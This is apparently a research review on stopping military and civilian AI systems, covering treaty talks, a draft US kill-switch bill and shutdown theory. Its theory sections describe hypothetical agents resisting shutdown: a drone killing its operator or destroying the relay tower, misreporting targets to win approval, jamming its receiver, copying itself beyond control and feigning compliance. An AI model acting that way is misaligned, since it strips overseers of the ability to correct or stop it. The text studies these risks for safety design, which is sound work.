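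The summit's document is less specific than Paragraph J about stopping a system. REAIM (2026) lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI and asks states to consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" before deployment. It also warns that advances in AI, possibly as far as artificial superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking such systems. But none of the 20 principles mentions disengaging, deactivating or otherwise stopping a system in use. The closest is a call for responsible design from planning through to "monitoring and decommissioning", but decommissioning means retiring a system at the end of its service, which doesn't require the ability to stop it during an operation.

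The REAIM summits may not return to the subject. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that it is unclear whether another will be held. It also notes that the document omits three of the five core recommendations from the summits' own expert commission.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, could in principle produce a binding rule. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. By September 2026, governments had agreed on a draft text with elements for a future instrument, and more than 70 of them had said they were ready to negotiate a treaty, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty.

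The convention's review conference that November did not start those negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that a group of experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

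The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant achievement" after more than ten years of discussion. It changes nothing yet about stopping a weapon, because the mandate sets a procedure and leaves the content open, and any provision on the subject in the September draft has no legal force. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons altogether. Such a ban would make the ability to stop a weapon less critical, because operators are most likely to need to stop the weapons that nobody can predict.

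### Two civilian rules

Lawmakers have been more specific about civilian AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026. A House draft dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, sets out the details.

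| | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Civilian AI that the Act classes as high-risk | AI that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop |
| Who must provide the means of stopping | The part of the military that develops the weapon | The provider of the system | A company that sells access to the AI and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
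| Who may stop the system | Trained operators, and the weapon's own software | The people assigned to oversee it | The company, or the homeland security secretary by order |
| When | When the weapon cannot keep an engagement within the intended limits | At the overseers' judgment | For an order, after one of the listed incidents |

Perez objects that a stop-button rule like Article 14's rarely resolves hard questions, such as what counts as the safe state in which a system must halt, how to handle a system that evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so European armies do not have to meet even this standard for such systems.

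The American draft is much more detailed. A company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The government would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving an operation to a backup. The difference between these measures and a full shutdown resembles the difference between disengaging and deactivating. The homeland security secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

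The secretary could order a stop after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model and its operating data, and the government would verify that the company had carried out the order.

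The list of incidents includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and an AI system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Unlike the Declaration, the bill covers a system that acts to stay on. But the remedy it provides is an order to use the same shutdown capability that the system may have undermined. The order would probably work if the system ran only in the company's data center, where staff can cut the power, but it would work less well if the system had copied itself to computers the company does not control.

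The draft also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", presumably so that companies can provoke bad behavior in the laboratory without risking a shutdown order. But an agent can escape from a test, and the draft does not make clear whether what it does outside the test would count.

Armed forces do not earn revenue from selling AI, so the bill would not require them to build anything. It could still affect them because the draft makes no exception for military customers. If an army relied on a commercial model and the homeland security secretary ordered the company to shut it down, the army could lose the model in the middle of an operation. Paragraph J does not address a shutdown ordered from outside the chain of command. The bill is not law, and according to Perez, Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI as of early October.

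### How rare binding stop rules are

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, and when the system may resume. The Kill Switch draft would cover evidence better but has no rule on resuming.

A government can sometimes stop an AI system without any such rule. In June 2026 the United States used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. The stop worked because the company controlled the service that ran the models and complied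 with the order, and neither condition holds for a weapon that has lost its communications link.

Perez also analyzed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible but absent, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are rough, and the pattern may not hold for armed forces.

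If it does carry over, it counts against the 2023 revision of the Declaration. Commanders already have the authority to order their own weapons to stop, but the weapons may not be able to receive the order and carry it out. The February text had asked states to build that ability into every system.

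## Theory: why an agent might resist being shut down

In May 2023, three months after American diplomats presented the February text, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated test in which a drone killed its operator. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023), he said the drone hunted surface-to-air missile sites while the human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, and when the operator refused a strike, the drone attacked the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

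No such test took place. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had published his remarks, that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), the thought experiment came from outside the military, but the fact-checkers could not find its source. Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible.

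His story illustrates an argument researchers have made since 2008, that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The story is not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

### The drone's arithmetic

Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". In a hypothetical example of this scoring, a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but its operator vetoes three of the strikes. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it prevents the vetoes, so it gains 30 points by interfering.

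The trainers now deduct 50 points for killing the operator. A drone that kills the operator ends up with 50, which is worse than obeying, but a drone that destroys the tower still gets 100. If the trainers penalize destroying the tower as well, the drone can fly behind a hill where the signal does not reach, or fire before the operator can answer. Each of these still earns 30 points more than obeying. Penalties therefore work only if the trainers anticipate every such method.

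Soares and colleagues reject penalties because, they argue, a penalty for deception gives an agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that fall outside the designers' definition of deception. They think it is a mistake to build a program that runs such a search, even if the designers expect it to fail. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

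Hamilton's story has a gap, though. In Verdict's quotation, the operator "would say yes, kill that threat". If the drone needs a yes before each strike, killing the operator would not help it, because no more approvals would come. Destroying the tower helps only if the drone may fire without a reply. An air force could therefore remove the incentive in the story with a rule that silence means no, but an enemy could then stop the drone by jamming its radio.

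That rule would still leave the drone some incentive to interfere. The drone would gain 30 points if the operator approved all ten strikes, and it could get that approval by reporting that the three doubtful sites are farther from houses than they are. The operator could still veto those strikes but would see no reason to.

### Instrumental convergence

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that this might not be easy, because self-preservation is a useful step toward most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point in 2012, writing that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Agents with very different goals would therefore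 converge on the same intermediate aims, which is why researchers call the idea instrumental convergence.

Thorstad sets out the argument about shutdown in three steps. An agent improves its chances of success by preserving itself, for many goals and in many situations. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation. Avoiding shutdown is one way to preserve themselves, so they are likely to do it.

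An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterward. Hamilton's drone gets points for destroying missile sites, not for surviving or silencing anyone, but vetoes reduce the number of sites it can destroy, so it can score more by silencing the operator who issues them.

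The same reasoning covers attempts to change an agent's goal. Suppose the engineers plan to load new software that gives the drone points for obeying vetoes. Until the update, the drone makes its choices using the old scoring system, under which the reprogrammed drone will score 70 instead of 100. The drone therefore has the same 30-point reason to avoid the update as it has to avoid the vetoes. Soares and colleagues stress that this holds even if the agent is intelligent enough to work out that its designers meant to give it a different goal. Knowing what the designers intended does not by itself make the agent pursue it.

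In the most worrying version, an agent behaves as its designers wish only until they can no longer correct it. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". The Pentagon's trials test whether engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough, but they would not reveal such an agent, because it would accept the update during the trial.

The argument shows what would help an agent reach its goal, but the agent may not do it. It may not notice that interference would help, or may lack the means. The gain may also be too small to matter. If Hamilton's drone has one site left, interference can bring it at most 10 points, and the drone might have to use fuel or a missile to get them.

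### Four conditions and Paragraph J

Soares and colleagues set four conditions that an agent would have to meet to be corrigible, so that people could rely on being able to stop it. The table shows how far these conditions overlap with Paragraph J, which describes what a state should have in place.

| Condition on the agent | Paragraph J | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Asks for part of this, as an example, and assumes the rest | The text gives disengaging or deactivating a system as one example of a response. A state that relies on this example assumes that the system will comply. |
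| It does not try to manipulate or deceive its operators | Assumes | Operators can detect unintended consequences only if what the system shows them is accurate. |
| It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them | Omits | A state could choose automatic fault reports as a safeguard, but the text does not mention them. |
| It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems | Omits | Paragraph I covers part of this, because states should ensure that learning has not degraded critical safety features. |

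The fourth condition is easy to overlook. An agent that coordinates twenty drones might write a small flight program for each of them. If those programs do not respond to a stop command, the drones will keep flying after the agent is switched off. Testing the agent's own off switch would not reveal this problem.

A state could satisfy Paragraph J with an agent that fails all four conditions if it surrounded the agent with strong enough barriers. The automated self-destruct system that Steene and Jenks give as their example is such a barrier, because it works whatever the rocket's guidance computer is doing. Soares and colleagues distrust barriers around agents, because an agent more intelligent than people might get past limits its designers thought were solid. They consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would rather build one that has no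 incentive to resist.

Building an agent with the right incentives is a sound ambition but a poor guide to what an armed force should do this year. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal yet met all their requirements. A state that waited for such an agent before adding any outside safeguard would have neither the agent nor the safeguard. The drafters' approach is reasonable for the many systems that cannot plan around a barrier, but it becomes less reliable as systems get better at planning.

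### The off-switch game

The goal of Hamilton's drone is to collect points. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a human and a robot to study an agent whose goal is to do whatever its operator would want, but which is unsure what that is.

The robot is considering a single action and does not know how good or bad it would be for the human. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can leave the off switch working by telling the human what it proposes to do and waiting for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

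Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot instead waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human will permit the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and the robot prefers to wait. Being switched off does not frustrate the robot's goal, because this human switches it off only when the action would have done harm.

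Real operators make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, either stopping a good action or permitting a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so the robot will still wait for an operator who is wrong 40% of the time.

Suppose a more confident robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.95 and bad with probability 0.05. With the same stakes, acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. The robot waits only if *e* is below about 0.095, so it no longer waits for an operator who is wrong one time in ten.

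| Operator's error rate | Value of waiting, doubtful robot | Its best choice | Value of waiting, confident robot | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | Wait | 9.5 | Wait |
| 5% | 5.3 | Wait | 8.98 | Wait |
| 10% | 4.6 | Wait | 8.45 | Act |
| 30% | 1.8 | Wait | 6.35 | Act |
| 50% | −1 | Switch itself off | 4.25 | Act |

Once the operator becomes too unreliable, the doubtful robot switches itself off because it expects the action to do more harm than good, while the confident robot goes ahead without asking. The confident robot's response is the one that worries safety researchers.

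The expected gain *G* is the probability that the action is good times its value if good. The expected loss *L* is the probability that the action is bad times the size of the loss if bad. Both robots wait as long as the error rate is below the smaller of *G* and *L*, divided by their sum. This limit is highest, at one half, when *G* and *L* are equal, and it falls toward zero as the robot becomes sure that the action is good or sure that it is bad.

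Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general results. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is the best choice only if the human always chooses correctly. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), they calculate the incentive to wait as

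Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, which measures the robot's uncertainty. π is the probability that the human permits the action. E[π′] is how steeply that probability rises, on average, as the action gets better, so it measures how much the human's decision reveals. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when Δ is positive. Uncertainty in the robot and good judgment in the human raise Δ, while a strong opinion in the robot combined with frequent overruling by the human lowers it. In the paper's model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption about operators than the single error rate used above.

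"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge whether the car is doing it.

### Confident weapons and fallible operators

Military operators often have to decide within seconds, with a poor video feed and little sleep, and the commands a robot receives may be fake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot would never gain by waiting for the human's choice if that choice were random. An enemy who can imitate the operator's stop signal brings the robot closer to this case, because the robot can then learn less from the signal about what the real operator wants.

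Armed forces also pay for accuracy. In the example, raising the robot's estimate that it is right from 60 to 95 percent lowers the highest operator error rate at which it will still accept a veto from about 43 to about 10 percent. A better target-recognition system could therefore have less reason to accept a veto than a worse one, unless the operators improve as well.

The confident robot may be right to ignore the operator, judged by the game's payoffs. With an error rate of 20 percent, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 7.4, so the human does better on average if the robot acts. A commander may still want the veto to work. The Declaration calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", and officers who answer for a strike need to be able to call it off, even if doing so turns out to be a mistake. The off-switch game cannot represent this need because it values only the result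 of the action.

The commander has a second reason, which is that the calculation uses the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and that estimate may be wrong. If the true probability is 0.6, the robot believes its action is worth 8.5 when it is really worth −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tell designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and not much use if it is underconfident.

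### Where the off-switch result breaks down

A robot's uncertainty about the reward gives it a reason to accept shutdown only if that uncertainty covers the right possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what it is. Carey constructs cases in which programmers' errors in describing the possible rewards remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the running example, a programmer might forget that the action can do harm. The robot then believes that the action is always worth +10. Acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10*e*, so the robot does better by acting than by waiting for an operator who ever makes a mistake. Even if the human presses the button frantically,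 the robot can't infer that the action is harmful, because its program doesn't include that possibility.

Soares and colleagues had raised the same difficulty in 2015. They described an agent whose designers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being turned off by people who want it to stop drugging them, because it is uncertain only about the details of the goal and not about whether the designers chose the right one.

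Later work has mostly narrowed the result. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a signal about their preferences, which the robot estimates using a machine learning model. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. If the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee this, however. In the table above, the confident robot still has some uncertainty at a 10 percent error rate but acts anyway.

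*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a version of the game by Garber and colleagues in which the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. In this version, giving the human more information can make the machine less willing to wait, because the decision to wait itself conveys information. A better display for the operator therefore does not always make a veto more secure in this model, though armed forces might expect it to.

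The original game also ends after one move, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather more information, and then decide for itself. A surveillance drone on a long mission constantly has other sources, so its initial doubt could give way to confidence without anybody changing its software.

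### Thornley's first theorem

The off-switch game concerns an agent that wants to serve its operator. Thornley's first theorem concerns a much broader class of agents. As Thorstad restates it, the agent is in a situation where it can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, in which case there is some chance of a press. It can lower that chance, or it can raise it. The theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent:

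- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available.
- Its preferences are consistent in order, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It does not care if some probability moves from one outcome to another that it ranks equally.
- It plans backward, by predicting what it would choose at the next step and using the prediction to judge its options now.
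- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to tamper with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Under these assumptions, if an agent prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses the button, it will reliably act to prevent a press. If it prefers the outcome it expects when somebody does press it, it will reliably act to cause a press.

For example, an agent might value staying on at 100 and shutting down at 70. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 20 percent chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. If it interferes and cuts that chance to 5 percent, its expected value is 98.5, so it interferes. If it valued shutting down at 120 instead, it would try to get someone to press the button.

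The theorem applies whatever the agent's goal is, as long as the agent prefers one of the two outcomes to the other. Several proposed designs start from the exception, an agent with no preference between them.

The agent in this example loses nothing by interfering, but Soares and colleagues prove a related result for cases where it would. They combine a normal goal with a reward for shutting down when the button is pressed. The agent will accept a given loss to make a press less likely if the reward is low enough, or more likely if the reward is high enough. The agent above gains 4.5 points by interfering, so it would not use up a missile worth 5 points to do it. Making the agent lose more by interfering therefore helps, but only until it has more to gain or finds a method that loses less.

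Nayebi proves that, for an agent that maximizes a single reward function, no choice of that function can satisfy all the formal requirements that Soares and colleagues placed on a shutdown button across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent gets no reward after shutting down, it can tamper with its own reward, and some states that people regard as catastrophic still give it a small reward. Such an agent would not stop, since a small reward is better than none. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every such environment, but it does not show whether a particular agent in a particular job would misbehave.

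### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts that these arguments are valid but denies that they establish as much as the people who use them want. He challenges the claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. In his view, each argument for this claim needs a further premise that nobody has adequately defended.

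The argument from instrumental convergence is missing a premise about the agent's other goals, such as respect for what people want. Concluding that the agent would resist shutdown requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. That conclusion is even harder to reach when catastrophe is at stake, because a catastrophe would ruin most things an agent might care about.

The drone example partly supports him. If the drone loses 15 points for each strike its operator would not have wanted, destroying the tower leaves it with 100 − 45 = 55 points, less than the 70 it gets for obeying. This one extra goal removes the incentive to destroy the tower. But the goal has to refer to what the operator wants. If the drone loses points only for strikes the operator has actually vetoed, it can destroy the tower before any veto arrives and keep its 100 points. Designers find the operator's wishes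 much harder to specify than whether a message arrived.

Thorstad objects to Thornley's theorem by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than not eat it, but drops it when told to. The theorem describes preferences like the dog's before the command. Thorstad adds an earlier step to Thornley's setting, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

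A shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong, and a sensible agent will take it into account. An agent that values staying on at 100 and shutting down at 70 might conclude from an urgent request that staying on carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −500. Staying on is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the agent prefers to shut down. Thorstad cites the off-switch game, which uses this reasoning, and a critique of it by Sven Neth.

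The request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent between tampering and not tampering when nobody has asked it for anything, but not after somebody has asked it to stop. Thornley's sixth assumption then fails. Thorstad does not dispute the other five, although he notes that some decision theorists do.

He also discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about the goals an agent might learn in training. Training corrects an agent's behavior only in the situations it meets there. Many different reward functions (rules that assign a value to each situation) would have produced the same good behavior in those situations, but they may lead to different choices in a new situation where the agent can shut down. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. For each reward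 function that makes shutting down the better choice, they construct a twin by swapping the value of being off with the value of some state that the agent can return to repeatedly. An agent that has learned the twin and is patient enough will stay on. With one such state, the chance that the agent favors shutdown is at most one half, and with enough of them the chance can be made arbitrarily low.

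Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. He argues that if training has taught an agent not to steal goats or garden snakes, it is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never met one. Modern systems learn general features such as theft and danger, and apply them to new cases. They may generalize about requests to stop in the same way. He agrees that training should include more such requests, but this practical recommendation does not follow from the theorem.

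### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad anticipates that defenders of the arguments could try to show that advanced agents would be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Thornley has argued that it would be difficult to create agents that always do what we want, or to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad answers that not always doing what people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

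Carey's cases support the defenders here. They show how an agent that is neither hostile nor stupid could disregard a shutdown request because its model of what people want is mistaken, though they do not show that such mistakes are common.

Another reply is that an agent's preference after a shutdown request does not help if the agent can avoid getting the request. In Thorstad's version, the request comes before the agent decides what to do about the button. But Hamilton's drone destroys the tower so that further vetoes will not reach it. Similarly, a dog that always drops things on command might run out of earshot with its prize if it has learned that the command is coming. Thorstad could answer that an agent that respects people's wishes would not avoid their requests either, and his definition of the problem includes not preventing shutdown requests. But this answer requires the agent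 to respect people's wishes from the start, so the request can no longer be what changes its mind.

His objections are also somewhat weaker in the military case, because he is writing about existential catastrophe. He can reasonably expect most goals to conflict with human extinction, but far fewer conflict with finishing an attack on a convoy that the operator has just recognized as an aid convoy. An armed force needs its systems to stop even when the stakes are far lower than extinction, and Paragraph J covers failures of every size.

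Thorstad is still right that the theorems do not show how likely resistance is. They show that certain kinds of agent would resist, so applying them to a particular system requires showing that it is one of those kinds. This may be fairly easy for a system trained on a single score, but it is much harder for one whose training has given it many goals that nobody can list.

### Which military systems are agents

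The theory applies to systems like Thornley's imaginary Robot, which has a goal, information that people can stop it, and a way to interfere with their doing so. Most of what Paragraph J covers lacks at least one of these features. A homing missile, which counts as autonomous under the Declaration, may be impossible to recall because it cannot receive the order. Explaining this does not require a theorem about preferences. Payroll software does not pursue a goal over time.

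AI pilots are closer to the kind of agent the theory describes, because they choose actions from moment to moment in pursuit of a goal. In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified test aircraft, through advanced fighter maneuvers on 12 test flights in California, Inside Unmanned Systems reported. But an AI pilot can fly these maneuvers without any information about its own off switch.

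A system might learn to avoid interruption even if it doesn't understand what an interruption is. If it trains on thousands of simulated missions and loses points whenever the operator intervenes, training may reinforce any behavior that happens to make interventions rarer, such as flying where the radio signal is weak. Hamilton's drone could have learned to attack the tower by hitting it once by accident and scoring better afterward. This could happen only if the simulation included the tower and allowed the drone to hit it. Testers could use the same kind of simulation to find the problem before the drone flew.

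The theory best fits a language model that controls software tools, for example to defend a network, break into an enemy's, or plan and order supplies. Such a model can read a message saying that someone plans to shut it down. It may also have the access to change a setting, copy files, or send a misleading report to the person deciding whether to shut it down. A model that can only give written advice has fewer options, but it can still try to talk its operator out of stopping it.

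Thorstad's objection about goals is also most persuasive for these systems, because training on human writing has taught them a great deal about what people mean when they say stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, cites eight theoretical works from 2008 to 2024 as reasons to think that agents may resist shutdown. But the seven recent models tested in the paper complied in the great majority of cases when they could verify the order.

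## Theory: designs for agents that accept shutdown

Under Thornley's first theorem, an agent has a reason to interfere with its off switch if it prefers either staying on or shutting down. Some researchers have tried to design agents without either preference. Others change how the agent learns, make shutdown its goal, or rank obedience above its task. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, names only three proposals validated in experiments. Many of the rest are hard to build with machine learning or to test on today's agents.

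### Paying the agent for being stopped

The simplest way to remove the preference is to compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down. Stuart Armstrong proposed this method, called utility indifference, in 2010. The previous section described an agent that values staying on at 100 and shutting down at 70, with a 20 percent chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Under utility indifference, the agent receives 30 extra points if someone presses the button. Its expected value is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (70 + 30) = 100. This value is the same however likely a press is, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing one.

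But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose a drone can save battery power worth one point by switching off the receiver for its stop commands. Its expected score is 101 with the receiver off and 100 with it on, so it switches the receiver off. This violates the condition from Soares and colleagues that an agent should preserve people's ability to shut it down.

The drone has no reason to prepare for a stop either. If its motor cuts out, crashing into a village is worse than landing in a field, but the compensation makes up the difference between continuing and stopping, whatever that difference is, so the drone gains nothing by flying over fields.

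### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent can learn to avoid interruption without any information about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

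Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to treat interruptions as external to its task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods in which an agent keeps a running estimate *Q* of how much each action is worth in each situation. After an action, it moves the estimate toward one of these targets:

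- Q-learning: *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is now in, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new situation, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

The warehouse robot's best action outside is to carry a box, so Q-learning assigns being outside a value of 1 (ignoring the discount), even if a person has just forced the robot to stop there. Sarsa also counts the forced stops, so it assigns being outside a value of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting boxes. Orseau and Armstrong state that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The change must exclude the operator's forced actions from Sarsa's estimates.

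Their proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which it cannot do if a stop command always works. Stop commands must therefore sometimes fail during learning, though less and less often. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, a stop succeeds with probability 1 − *c*/√*n* after *n* visits to a situation. If *c* is 1, that is 90 percent after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000. A smaller *c* makes failed stops rarer but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. An armed force could accept failed stops in a simulator but could hardly accept them in a live weapon.

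Like utility indifference, safe interruptibility gives an agent no reason to repair a broken stop button, because the agent behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again.

### What this means for Paragraph I

Under paragraph I of the Declaration, states should ensure that military AI that keeps learning after deployment has not lost its critical safety features. The warehouse robot would pass an inspection, because it would stop if an inspector pressed its button. The inspection would not reveal that the robot has learned to stay where nobody needs to press the button.

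A patrol boat that learns from its own missions could score better in waters where the radio link is poor, if operators break off fewer missions there, and so start to favor those waters. Its off switch would still work, but the poor link would make it less useful.

The monitoring that Paragraph I suggests would catch this only if it covered the boat's behavior as well as its switch. Engineers could train one copy of the software with interruptions and another without, then compare their routes. They could also end the learning before deployment. Orseau and Armstrong note that the real difficulty is interrupting an agent that is still learning, because an agent that has already learned the best behavior can be interrupted safely. Fixing the software would prevent the boat from learning to avoid its operators, but also from adapting to a new enemy tactic.

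### A short run and a long run

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until the agent shuts down. Having no preference between a short run and a long one differs from being indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would choose the long run if it earned one extra point, while Thornley's agent would still have no preference. In practice, an agent without a preference chooses at random.

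Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The run ends after two moves, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If the agent steps on a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An ordinary agent always presses the button. Thornley's agent prefers 4 to 2 in a three-move run and 2 to nothing in a two-move run, but it has no preference between the best two-move run and the best three-move run. It presses the button half the time and then takes the best coin it can reach.

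Researchers train this behavior by making the agent repeat the same gridworld without any memory of its earlier runs. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

*m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *a* is how many times it has already chosen that length. λ is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the gridworld experiments.

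If the agent chooses the long run first and takes the coin worth 4, it earns 0.9⁰ × 4/4 = 1. On the next run, it earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it chooses the long run again, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, if it switches to the short run and takes the coin worth 2. It cannot deliberately alternate because it cannot remember its last choice. Always choosing the long run earns 1.95 over two runs, while choosing at random earns 2.00 on average. The gap grows with more runs. The experiments used series of 32, and an agent that always chose the long run would earn only about 0.2 on the last one.

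On real missions, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences never accepts a lower score at every run length to make a longer or shorter run more likely. For example, a drone might score 10 if its operator ends the mission early and 20 if the mission runs to the end, with each outcome equally likely. The drone would not jam its own receiver if doing so lowered its score by one point in either case, even if jamming raised the chance of a full mission from 50 to 90 percent.

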